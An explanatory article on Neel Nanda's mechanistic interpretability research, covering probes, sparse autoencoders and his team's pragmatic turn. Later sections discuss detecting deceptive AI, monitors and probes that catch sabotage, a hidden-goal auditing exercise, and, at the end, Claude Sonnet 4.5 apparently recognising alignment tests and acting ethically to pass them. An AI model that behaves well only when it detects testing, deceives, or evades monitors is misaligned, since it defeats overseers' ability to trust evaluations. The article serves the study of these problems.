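# Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability and its realistic role in AI safety

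## Who is Neel Nanda, and what did he first hope interpretability would achieve?

Neel Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Mechanistic interpretability is the use of a neural network's internal numbers to understand or explain its behaviour. The field exists because engineers do not write the rules that a modern AI system follows. Instead, a training process adjusts the system's numbers, often billions of them, until it performs well, but does not produce an explanation of how it works. Nanda came to the field hoping that researchers could recover a more or less complete explanation. He has since become more pessimistic, a change that *Neel Nanda*, his mentor profile at the research training programme MATS, dates to mid-2024. In December 2025, his team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering and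 towards specific safety problems.

Nanda writes on his website that he graduated from Cambridge in 2020 with a degree in pure mathematics, and interned at the trading firms Jane Street and Jump. He then did research internships before joining the AI company Anthropic, where he worked under Chris Olah, who led its work on reverse-engineering language models. By early 2023, when he appeared on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast on AI safety research, he had left Anthropic, was working independently and was about to join DeepMind. He expected to be an individual researcher there, but the team's lead stepped down a few months after he arrived, and he told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he ended up running the team "by accident". He has no doctorate, and considers the years he saved by not doing one an advantage.

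### Features, probes and circuits in a game-playing network

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer has attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The attention heads copy information from one position in the text to another. The MLP is a bank of simple units called neurons that processes each position separately. Training fixes the weights, the numbers that determine what each part computes. Activations are the lists of numbers each layer computes while processing an input, so they change with every input.

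A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally. Much of Nanda's early work relied on the idea that a feature is often a direction in the activations. For example, a layer's activation with 512 numbers is a point in 512-dimensional space, and moving that point along the feature's direction makes the property more or less present.

The board game Othello provided a clean test of the idea that features are directions. Two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight grid, and each move flips the opposing discs it encloses. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained only to predict legal next moves from lists of earlier moves, without being given the rules or shown a board. The researchers could still recover the position of the discs from its activations, but they did it best with a non-linear probe, which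 is itself a small neural network. A linear probe, a simple classifier that takes weighted sums of the activations, did much worse, which counted against the idea that features are directions.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) attributed the poor accuracy of linear probes on Othello-GPT to the choice of property. Linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" classified about 75% of squares correctly at best, against 62% for guessing the most likely colour. When they relabelled the squares as "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the viewpoint of whoever moves next, accuracy reached 99.6%. Othello-GPT predicts both players' moves, so the same disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. Converting "mine" to "black" requires combining it with whose turn it is, which a linear probe cannot do because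 it only computes a weighted sum.

A probe shows only that information is present, and the network might never use it. To test whether it did, Nanda and his co-authors took the probe's direction for "mine" at a chosen square and added a multiple of it to the activations at every layer. (A direction added or subtracted in this way is called a steering vector.) They then checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the altered board. Over 1,000 test positions, the predictions contained an average of 2.72 errors without the edit and 0.10 with it.

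The same paper describes a small circuit, a set of connected network parts that together carry out one identifiable computation. When a square has been played, attention heads in the first layer copy that information to later positions in the move list. Their output there points almost directly opposite to the "empty" direction, and after these heads, a probe can tell empty squares from filled ones with 98.9% accuracy. The account was incomplete, though. From about the middle of the game onwards, the correct moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board did, so some other, simpler computation must have been running alongside. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, later found board representations in seven different language models that they trained on the game.

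Othello-GPT is an easy case in one respect, because its world has only 64 squares. A general language model must handle far more features than it has neurons. Superposition is the hypothesis that it does so by letting features overlap, which would explain why a single neuron often responds to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars in one well-known image network. Researchers later built sparse autoencoders, secondary networks meant to separate the overlapping features. Not everyone still accepts the hypothesis. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the field misread its classic evidence. Nanda disputes that conclusion, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026).

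### The hope of checking a model's goals

While at Anthropic, Nanda listed 19 reasons he had heard for thinking interpretability would make AI safer. He wrote the list, *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022), in one to three hours. Some entries concern research, where interpretability could show why a model gives a bad answer or turn up real examples of dangers that were still theoretical. Others concern institutions, such as regulators who could demand an inspection before a company releases a system. In one entry, Nanda offers little argument and just asks in what world understanding these systems would not help.

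Auditing was the entry that excited Nanda most relative to the colleagues who discussed the list with him. Developers would train a system, look inside it for signs that its goals differed from theirs, and release it only if they were confident it was safe. He listed detecting deception separately, as a lower bar than a full audit, and thought it might be possible even if interpretability proved harder than he hoped.

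He argued that training corrects a model's outputs but gives it no feedback on how it represents its thoughts. A model could therefore become very good at deceptive outputs while leaving the deception plain to anyone who could read its activations. Similarly, if sophisticated aliens were reading his own mind, he would have no idea how to think deceptive thoughts that their instruments would miss. He was sceptical of using interpretability tools in training because the model would then get feedback on its thoughts, which could make the tools stop working.

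Others in the discussion held the reverse view, though nobody had the evidence to settle the question in 2022. A model that knew about the scanning might learn to act out of habit, with no deceptive thought present at the time. A tool used during training could also catch a clumsy deceiver before it became a skilled one.

On AXRP the following year, Nanda compared the aim to recovering source code from a compiled program, and called it an "extremely high standard". He cared more about deciding whether a particular system was doing good or bad things than about understanding deep learning in general, which he thought might even do harm by speeding up AI development. He said it would be "reasonably useful" if a large team could look for misalignment in one model over two years. A method that let people judge within a day whether a model was deceptive would be much more valuable.

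### Modular addition, the model success

The best reason to believe that a neural network contains something like source code came from a very small one. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons to add modulo 113. In this arithmetic, numbers wrap round after 112, like hours on a clock, so 70 + 60 gives 17 rather than 130. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

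Networks trained on this task show a behaviour known as grokking. This one soon answered every training pair correctly but failed on new pairs, which suggested it had memorised the training data. After around 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new pairs rose quickly to nearly 100%. Nanda reverse-engineered the trained network to find out what it had learned.

It had learned trigonometry. The network turns each input number into an angle, and stores the sine and cosine of that angle. It does this at five frequencies, w = 2πk/113 with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The attention heads and neurons then combine the inputs a and b using the identity

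cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

and its counterpart for the sine. Finally, for every candidate answer c from 0 to 112, the output weights compute cos(w(a+b−c)) at each frequency and add up the results. The candidate with the highest total wins.

A cosine is largest, at 1, when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns. If c is the right answer, a+b−c is either 0 or 113, and at 113 the angle is 2πk, exactly k full turns. All five cosines therefore equal 1. For any other c, each cosine falls short. One frequency alone would not separate the candidates well, because some wrong answers come very close to a whole number of turns. Take a = 70 and b = 60 again, and give the five frequencies equal weight, as the real network does only roughly:

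| k | c = 17 (correct) | c = 25 (off by 8) | c = 18 (off by 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.712 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 | −0.367 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 | −0.651 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 | −0.692 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 | −0.969 |
| Total | 5 | 1.395 | −1.967 |

At k = 14, the wrong answer 25 scores almost the same as the right one, because 14 × 8 = 112, which is one short of 113. At k = 35, it scores close to the minimum. The waves reinforce each other at the correct answer and mostly cancel elsewhere.

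Nanda and his coauthors then tested their explanation. The five cosine terms accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. Deleting any one of the five frequencies sharply raised the loss, a measure of how wrong a network's predictions are. Deleting everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%, so the remainder was mostly noise. Four more networks, started from different random weights, used the same method with other frequencies. The paper's claim to have fully reverse-engineered the network is slightly overstated, because a single frequency described only 433 of the 512 neurons well. Still, no one had such a complete account of a large language model.

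Knowing the final algorithm let the authors look back through training with two progress measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the output, and it shows how well the trigonometric circuit performs by itself. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing just those frequencies, and it shows how far the network can still get by memorising. Together they divide the training into three phases:

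- Memorisation, up to about pass 1,400. The network learns its training pairs and makes no use of the key frequencies.
- Circuit formation, from 1,400 to 9,400. Restricted loss starts to fall and excluded loss rises, while ordinary training and test loss hardly move. The network is changing methods with no outward sign of it.
- Cleanup, from 9,400 to 14,000. Weight decay, a training rule that penalises large weights, strips out the memorised answers, and test loss suddenly drops.

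So the jump in ability came after the circuit had formed. This was an attractive result for safety because people worry about AI systems that acquire a dangerous ability without warning, and here an apparent leap had a gradual, measurable cause. But Nanda and colleagues needed the finished circuit to define their measures, and they had no way to predict when the jump would come. They also acknowledged that the work required a lot of manual effort and that the measures applied to small networks on one task.

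The finding has held up, and later work has added to it. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes work by Zhong and colleagues showing that some networks learn a different algorithm for modular addition, nicknamed "pizza" in contrast to Nanda's "clock", and that one network can run several algorithms in parallel. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) treats modular addition as solved and extends the analysis to multiplication, which a small transformer turns into addition using discrete logarithms.

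### Two attempts on language models

The network was trained only on addition modulo 113, which has a neat solution. DeepMind researchers spent part of 2023 finding out how much of the method would carry over to models trained on ordinary text.

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, including Nanda, studied how Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, answers multiple-choice questions. They examined how the model finds the matching letter once it has the right answer, but not how it knows that answer. Finding the letter is harder than it sounds. When they had to give the letter, a 7-billion-parameter version scored 26%, about what guessing would yield, while the large model scored 68%.

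The researchers mainly used activation patching. They ran the model on two questions with different correct letters, copied the activations of chosen parts from one run into the other, and checked whether the answer changed to match. Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads, 64 in each of its 80 layers. 32 heads and 13 MLPs accounted for 80% of the direct effect favouring the correct letter, and patching those 45 parts together recovered most of the model's performance. Some of the 32 were "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the label of the right option and copy it to the output.

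The researchers located the relevant parts of the model but had more trouble working out what information they carried. They guessed that the heads used a feature such as "third item in a list", and they could compress the relevant signals into three dimensions without hurting performance on ordinary questions. If the guess were right, changing the labels should not matter. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the compressed signals recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the labels 1 to 4, the heads seemed to contribute nothing, though Chinchilla did badly at that version of the task anyway. The guess was only partly right, since the heads apparently combined general information about list position with something specific to the letters ABCD.

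*Fact Finding*, a series of posts from December 2023 with Nanda as research lead, studied how language models recall facts. The Google DeepMind team asked how Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, gets from an athlete's name to a sport. They used about 1,500 athletes who played baseball, basketball or American football. For two-token names, they narrowed the relevant part of the model to five successive MLP layers that still gave the right sport 86% of the time, but they still had to explain how those layers worked.

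Neither a first name nor a surname is enough to tell which sport someone played. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, but it doesn't follow that a Michael Duncan would. The layers must respond to the combination. In three experiments, the team found evidence against their simplest hypothesis, which was that individual neurons would each fire only when both parts of a name were present and then output everything the model had stored about that person.

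- The five layers should have worked independently of one another. Cutting the connections between them damaged performance.
- The same neurons should have mattered for every fact about one person. Across nine facts about Michael Jordan, a neuron's importance for one fact mostly told the team nothing about its importance for another.
- The neurons that directly pushed the output towards a sport should have been detecting the combination themselves. The median neuron did about 23% of that work, and the rest had happened in earlier layers.

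The team then tried a two-stage account called "hash and lookup", in which the early layers scramble each name into a pattern unlike any other name's and later layers match that pattern to a sport. Since scrambling alone carries no information about sports, a linear probe should have done no better than chance in the early layers and then improved abruptly. Instead, its accuracy rose fairly smoothly. A looser version, in which the early layers also hold some knowledge of sports, fitted most of the evidence, but the team admitted that it was extremely hard to disprove.

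They did find one neuron that responded more to baseball players than to other athletes, and removing it raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. On Wikipedia text, the neuron also responded to the word "External" in "External Links". They concluded in the post that they had "mostly failed at the ambitious version of this goal".

Their explanation for the failure also accounts for the earlier success. Modular addition follows a rule, and training can find a compact circuit for it. No rule connects the name George Brett to baseball, so a network has to memorise the pair, and it can spread thousands of such pairs across its neurons in ways that leave no meaningful intermediate steps to discover. The team took this as evidence against reverse-engineering everything in a model, but did not yet think it prevented interpretability from helping with safety. They argued that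 researchers could treat fact recall as a black box and study how later layers use its output. This was sensible in 2023, but it assumed that the computations relevant to safety would resemble addition more than fact recall, which neither study had tested.

### Teaching the methods

Nanda has probably influenced the field as much by training other people as by his own results. He created TransformerLens, an open-source library for reading and editing a language model's activations, which he and his co-authors used for the Othello experiments. His "200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability" gave newcomers research questions to start on. He also wrote introductory guides and recorded tutorials, including one on building the language model GPT-2 from scratch. The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability* introduces him as a researcher also known for his YouTube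 channel.

He does most of his mentoring through MATS, where his group does full-time research twice a year. MATS says he has about 50 alumni. He told 80,000 Hours that, unlike many researchers, he finds supervision fun, and that he can achieve far more by making 10 or 20 other people better at research than by working alone. His interviewer estimated that seven of the people he had mentored were then doing important work at frontier AI companies, and that several more were in government or regulatory roles.

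## Why did his team cut back its research on sparse autoencoders?

Nanda's team spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders (SAEs), then announced in March 2025 that it would make them a lower priority. SAEs had detected harmful requests less well than linear probes, a far simpler method, and several other tests of their usefulness had also gone badly.

Researchers were initially enthusiastic about SAEs because of superposition. If a model's features overlap, reading its neurons one at a time won't reveal them. A linear probe can find a feature's direction, but only if someone has already thought of the property and collected labelled examples of it. An SAE needs no labels. It is meant to recover all the features at one point in a model together, and researchers then work out what each one means. This appealed strongly to anyone who hoped to audit a model for goals they could not name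 in advance.

### How an SAE works

An SAE is a small network trained on a large sample of another model's activations. It turns each activation x into a much longer list of numbers, f(x), in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild x from that list. The first step is the encoder and the second is the decoder:

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Training sets the matrices W and the constants b. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry in the long list is a latent and has its own direction, which is one column of W_dec. The rebuilt activation x̂ is therefore a constant plus a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each latent matches one of the model's features, but the formulas don't guarantee it.

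The loss has two parts:

Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M)

The first part is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, adds up the values of all M latents, and λ sets the weight of that sum. Without a penalty, the SAE could use thousands of latents for every activation, and nobody could interpret the result. Researchers actually want to limit the number of active latents, called L0. But that number changes in whole steps, so it has no slope for training to follow, and early SAEs used the sum instead.

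The substitute distorts the latents' values by making them too small, which researchers call shrinkage. Suppose one latent's value, f, should be 1 and λ is also 1, so the loss is (1 − f)² + f. The loss is 1 at the correct value, f = 1, but reaches its minimum of 0.75 at f = ½, so training settles on half the true value. A smaller λ reduces the error, since the value that minimizes the loss is 1 − λ/2, but never removes it.

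### Gated SAEs, JumpReLU and Gemma Scope

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that the encoder both decides which latents are active and estimates how large each one should be, and that only the decision needs a penalty. The Gated SAE separates the two jobs and penalises only the first. In models of up to 7 billion parameters, this fixed shrinkage, and the SAE needed about half as many active latents for a comparable reconstruction. Nanda co-authored this paper and the two that followed.

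The gate turned out to be equivalent to giving each latent a threshold. Below the threshold θ the latent is zero, and above it the value passes through unchanged. This function is called JumpReLU. A toy example in the Gated SAE paper shows why it helps. Because features overlap, the encoder picks up some signal for a feature even when the feature is absent. Say its readings scatter around 0 when the feature is absent and around 2 when it is present:

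| Encoder's reading | ReLU, cut-off at 0 | ReLU, cut-off at 1 | JumpReLU, threshold at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (feature absent) | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 (feature present) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2.5 (feature present) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

With the cut-off at 0, ReLU lets the noise through. Moving the cut-off to 1 blocks the noise but also subtracts 1 from every real reading. Multiplying every reading by the same number can't repair that, because 1.5 has shrunk to 0.5, a third of its value, while 2.5 has shrunk to 1.5, three-fifths of its value.

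In *Jumping Ahead* (2024), Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues built SAEs on this function and replaced the L1 penalty with one proportional to the number of active latents, λ‖f(x)‖₀. Each active latent then adds the same amount to the penalty whatever its value, so the penalty no longer shrinks it. To make up for the missing slope, they used the readings close to a threshold to estimate how the average loss over many activations would change if that threshold moved slightly. On Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models, JumpReLU SAEs gave more faithful reconstructions than Gated SAEs at any given level of sparsity. They also matched or slightly beat TopK SAEs, which keep only the K largest latents.

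The team then trained SAEs for other researchers to use, since few outside industry could afford to train a full set. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) covered every layer of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, and selected layers of the 27-billion version. The main release contained more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total, though many of the latents probably overlapped. Training them took more than 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3, and the team saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk, roughly 20 million gigabytes. The team noted at the time that the field had no agreed way to measure how good an SAE was.

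### What the reconstruction loses

Researchers usually test an SAE by replacing a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measuring how much worse the model predicts text. Papers often report the result as "loss recovered", which compares the damage with that caused by replacing the activations with zeros. This can make a poor reconstruction look good. One of the Gated SAEs, with an average of 12 active latents at layer 20 of Gemma 7B, recovered 97% of the loss even though it raised the model's loss from 2.54 to 3.03. The percentage is high only because zeroing the layer raises the loss to 19.59.

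In 2024, the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq proposed a more demanding comparison. He asked how much compute it would take to train a model that performed only as well as the original did with an SAE inserted. For the best SAEs he knew of, he estimated less than a tenth of the original training compute, and in many cases less than a hundredth. The best reported figure he could find was about a tenth, for an OpenAI SAE with 16 million latents trained on GPT-4. Those estimates were for an SAE at a single layer, and tracing a circuit would require SAEs at several layers.

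Nanda replied that the problem was real, easy to overlook and bad, although he thought the conversion into compute was hard to do reliably. He guessed that SAEs could still be useful, and that researchers should judge them by how much they helped with practical tasks. This view is reasonable for many purposes, because a partial description can still explain a particular behaviour. It is less reassuring for an audit, because the SAE could drop something that matters.

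### No single correct dictionary

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025), which Nanda co-authored, presents evidence that even a very large SAE would not list all of a model's true features. Researchers could hope that it would, because a larger dictionary misses less.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" compared SAEs of different sizes on GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries from 768 to 98,304 latents, by adding latents from larger SAEs to smaller ones. Some of the added latents improved the reconstruction because they carried information the smaller SAE had missed. Others made it worse because the smaller SAE already represented the same information in another form.

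The large SAEs had a different fault. Many of their latents combined several concepts. When the researchers trained a second SAE on the first one's dictionary of directions, it split a latent for "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. The sparsity penalty encourages such combinations. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, an SAE with six latents needs two of them to describe a blue square. An SAE with nine latents, one for each combination, needs only one, so it gets a lower penalty even though it describes the model less well.

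Leask and colleagues advised researchers to try several SAE sizes and keep whichever suits the task. Their finding still stands in late 2026. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites it as a reason not to treat latents as a model's mechanisms. The paper also cites newer evidence that individual latents can differ between separately trained SAEs while the wider subspaces they occupy stay much the same. So SAEs seem to pick up real structure, but how they divide it up depends partly on training.

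### The harmful-intent test

Nobody has a list of a model's true features to check an SAE against, so the team tested SAEs on a task that matters even to people with no interest in interpretability. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the results in a March 2025 post, *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*.

The task was to use the activations of Gemma 2 9B's chat version to detect harmful user requests. The researchers added jailbreaks, text designed to make a model drop its safeguards, to some of the harmful requests. They also disguised some harmless ones as harmful, for example by asking only how many words a dangerous-looking text contained. They trained the detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises that the detectors had not seen.

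The team compared ordinary linear probes, which use the whole activation, with probes that could use only a few SAE latents. They expected the ordinary probes to do better on familiar data but the SAE probes to do better on unfamiliar data, because a detector built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training examples.

The ordinary probes were almost perfect, with an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on unfamiliar data. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. Probes using a single SAE latent could not even fit the training examples. Probes using about 20 latents did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

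One problem was that an original Gemma Scope SAE discarded information that a linear probe needed to generalise. A probe that the team trained on the SAE's reconstructed activations did only 0.0018 worse than the ordinary probe on familiar test prompts, but 0.048 worse on unfamiliar ones. The team could not say whether better SAEs would solve the problem. Even with better SAEs, "harmful intent" might depend on too many things for a few latents to capture.

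The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs in one way. Early on, the team noticed that one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. They cleaned up the data, which also stopped the linear probes from learning to rely on question marks.

### A test on 113 datasets

One task could have been a bad choice, but *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025), with Nanda as the primary senior author, made a much broader comparison. It used 113 classification tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to identifying basketball players, and concentrated on four situations in which the researchers thought SAEs might help: few training examples, classes of very uneven size, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data.

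SAE probes did not help on average in any of the four. Where possible, the researchers used held-out data to choose the best method for each task, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. This prevented a lucky result on the test set from counting in an SAE's favour.

In one failure that was easy to trace, a single latent detected the phrase "living room" with a score of 0.99 in English. It scored 0.64 on French translations because it was not active on the French phrase at all. A person reading its label would have thought it represented the concept of a living room, but it was closer to representing the English words.

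The study also showed how easily a weak comparison can make SAEs look better than they are. Probes that read SAE latents at the last token beat the ordinary methods on only 2.2% of datasets. Researchers at Anthropic had previously reported a small advantage for SAEs when they combined latents from every token, and when Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share rose to 19.6%. But the ordinary probes were still using only the last token, and when they were given every token too, the share fell to 8.7%. In a follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledged that they had repeatedly been misled by promising results in this way, and that they had "really wanted SAEs to win".

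They also compared eight SAE designs from the previous two years, including Gated and JumpReLU. Newer designs did slightly better on ordinary data, but the difference was not statistically significant. This was awkward for Nanda's team because their main technical achievement with SAEs, better reconstruction with fewer latents, had apparently done little to improve SAEs' performance on these tasks.

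### Did the tests measure the right thing?

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, thought the team had drawn the wrong lesson. He argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce better detectors, because relying on fewer concepts does not necessarily make a detector generalise better. He also pointed out that someone who uses a linear probe purely as a classifier learns nothing about how the model works. If such a probe outperforms an SAE, the result counts against the need for interpretability in general as much as against SAEs.

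In the exchange with Marks, Nanda said that more than one experiment had changed his mind. Attempts to use SAEs for other things, such as making a model forget dangerous knowledge, had failed too. Researchers also kept finding compound latents, missing features and other faults. The few successes seemed niche or contrived, and he thought good uses would have been easier to find if SAEs were as good as people had hoped. He would have accepted SAE probes that were a little worse than linear ones, but a large gap suggested to him that the SAEs had not found the right concepts.

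Marks is right that the probing results alone are weak evidence of whether latents describe a model accurately. But the evidence from reconstruction and the compound latents bears directly on that question, and it was also discouraging. The decision to cut back makes more sense as a response to all of these results than to the harmful-intent test alone.

### What SAEs are still good for

Smith and colleagues wrote that SAEs were not useless and that they would keep using them, but that SAEs were unlikely to be a "game-changer" and the field was probably somewhat over-invested in them. They wanted less work on improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, and more on why SAEs fail. The team itself planned to study other subjects, including how training changes a model and how to interpret models that reason at length before answering.

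Nanda told Marks that most of the good applications he had seen involved discovery, where a researcher uses latents to come up with hypotheses. For example, in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), a study of hallucination, Ferrando, Obeso, Rajamanoharan and Nanda used Gemma Scope to find latents that were active when the text named a person or film the model could recall facts about, and others that were active when it did not recognise the name. Turning up the "unknown" latents could make the chat model decline questions about famous people, while turning up the "known" ones could make it invent facts about people it did not recognise. A linear probe could detect the same distinction, but only after a researcher had thought to look for it.

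Even for discovery, simpler methods sometimes do as well. For example, SAE latents exposed flaws in datasets, but Kantamneni and colleagues found the same flaws by looking at which texts a linear probe responded to most strongly. The negative results on detection also have exceptions, including a study in which SAEs were better at picking out personal data.

Marks also saw a use for latents in removing an unwanted concept when nobody has data that isolates it. He and his colleagues had used them to stop a classifier from relying on gender when it guessed people's professions, without any examples labelled by gender. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too. Marks took this to mean that the task had been easier than he thought, but he still expected the approach to be useful where no such shortcut exists.

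The team continued to make SAEs for other researchers. In December 2025 it released Gemma Scope 2, which covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gemma Scope 2* that they were responding to a surge of research that used SAEs to study complicated behaviour. The release therefore includes transcoders, which imitate what an MLP layer computes instead of rebuilding its activations as SAEs do, and versions that follow features across several layers. These are meant for tracing how a model reaches an answer, a use that neither of the probing studies had tested.

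## What does he now think interpretability can do for AI safety?

Nanda now expects interpretability to make AI systems somewhat safer, but no longer expects it to prove that any system is safe. He told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he used to see a low chance of interpretability being "an incredibly big deal" and now saw a high chance of it being "a medium big deal". He has lowered his hopes most for detecting deception, which was one of the field's main aims from the start.

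### Why finding nothing proves little

Two months before that interview, Nanda published a post that 80,000 Hours cites as "Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI". In it he rejects an argument he used to accept, that a model's internal processing is harder to fake than its outputs and so people must look inside a model before they can trust it. He agrees that outputs can mislead, but objects that people hold behavioural tests to a stricter standard than interpretability.

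Interpretability tools miss things, as the reconstruction errors of SAEs showed. Nanda expects researchers to get only "noisy partial approximations" to a list of a model's concepts. Even a complete list might have no entry for deception, because lying could come from many simple rules of thumb acting together.

This makes a negative result hard to interpret. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one model in ten is deceptive, and that a tool flags 60% of deceptive models and 1% of honest ones. If the tool flags a model, the probability that it is deceptive rises from 10% to 87%, but if the tool finds nothing, the probability falls only to about 4%. Lowering it to 0.1% would require catching about 99% of deceptive models. Researchers could measure that rate on models they had trained to deceive, but a model that learned deception on its own might represent it differently. Nanda is therefore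 more hopeful about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment than to rule it out.

Experiments on the model's internals don't fully solve the problem. Researchers usually check what a part does by deleting it and seeing whether the behaviour changes, but other parts of the network often compensate, which is called self-repair. If part A normally adds 4 points to an answer's score, and part B adds 3 points only when A is missing, deleting A lowers the score by just 1, which makes A look much less important than it is. Nanda, Smith and their co-authors list self-repair among the reasons that near-complete reverse-engineering still seems far out of reach.

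They also describe networks as having some legible structure plus a long tail of messy heuristics. A model asked what sport Michael Jordan plays may look up the fact, but it may also lean towards basketball because of the word "Jordan" or because basketball is a common sport. A full explanation would have to cover every such influence. Nanda guesses that important capabilities, including deception, belong to the legible part. If he is right, partial understanding could be very useful, but he admits he can't be sure.

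He has kept some of his earlier optimism. He still thinks a model would find it very difficult to hide its thoughts from internal tools, as long as developers don't train it against them. He also limits his pessimism to research by humans along current lines, since he doesn't feel he can predict what thousands of AIs doing research might discover. And he doesn't think any other field can guarantee that a model is honest, which he compares to guaranteeing that "this human will never betray you".

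### What an imperfect tool adds

Without a guarantee, Nanda wants a portfolio of safeguards that fail in different ways. Suppose one monitor reads a model's written output, a probe reads its activations, and each misses 10% of sabotage attempts. Together they miss only 1% if their mistakes are unrelated, but still 10% if they miss the same attempts. Real monitors will fall somewhere in between, but a probe has a good chance of making different mistakes because it doesn't rely on what the model writes.

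He described three ways a company could use interpretability. Before release, it can help testers find out whether a model is behaving well only because it has recognised that it is being tested. During use, it can provide monitoring that takes little compute. After an incident, it can help investigators decide whether the model was pursuing a bad goal or was just confused.

All three are forms of diagnosis, which Nanda considers the field's main strength. Developers have many ways to change a model's behaviour but few ways to understand it. If a probe showed that someone was using a model to build a bioweapon, he would rather turn the model off than try to subtract the "bioweapons" direction from its activations.

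### Goals first, methods second

On 1 December 2025, Nanda, Smith and six colleagues published "A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability", which explains how the team now chooses its research. A project starts with a safety goal, such as stopping future models from acting differently when they are being tested. Nobody can experiment on future models, so the researchers pick a measurable "proxy task" on today's models to stand in for the goal. They try the simplest methods first, including changing the prompt, reading the model's reasoning, training a probe or adding a steering vector. They develop something more complicated only if those fail.

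A proxy task is useful only if success on it would convince the researchers that they had made progress on the real goal, and they have to keep checking that it still would. For example, a lie detector that recognises only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" could score very well on a benchmark but still miss a strategic liar. One of the team's favourite examples is an exercise by Marks and colleagues, who trained a hidden goal into a model and asked teams of other researchers to find it. Most teams did, but their data included some obviously suspicious training documents, so some solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search.

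Nanda still leaves room for curiosity. In a talk the same month, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) recommended choosing a promising setting, exploring it freely and checking in after a fixed period; his team aims for two weeks. Researchers should then look for an objective task that confirms they have found something. If there isn't one, they should try another approach or problem. His team explored transcripts from the training of Gemini 3 Pro this way, and found some evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) and apparent frustration, including the line "My trust in reality is fading".

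The method rests on two premises about time. First, the team wants its work to pay off within about ten years. Second, it takes seriously the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, will arrive two to five years after the post, between late 2027 and late 2030. It therefore particularly values research that would help by then. The team says it is uncertain about the date and that either premise alone supports some of its approach. It would want regular feedback from experiments even if AGI were 20 years away.

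The approach also includes work that is not strictly mechanistic interpretability, such as using a model's internals without explaining anything, or explaining its behaviour without looking at its internals. The team's main examples include one of each.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the measured rate of misalignment fell unexpectedly to 0%. Sonnet had become much better at recognising tests, and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

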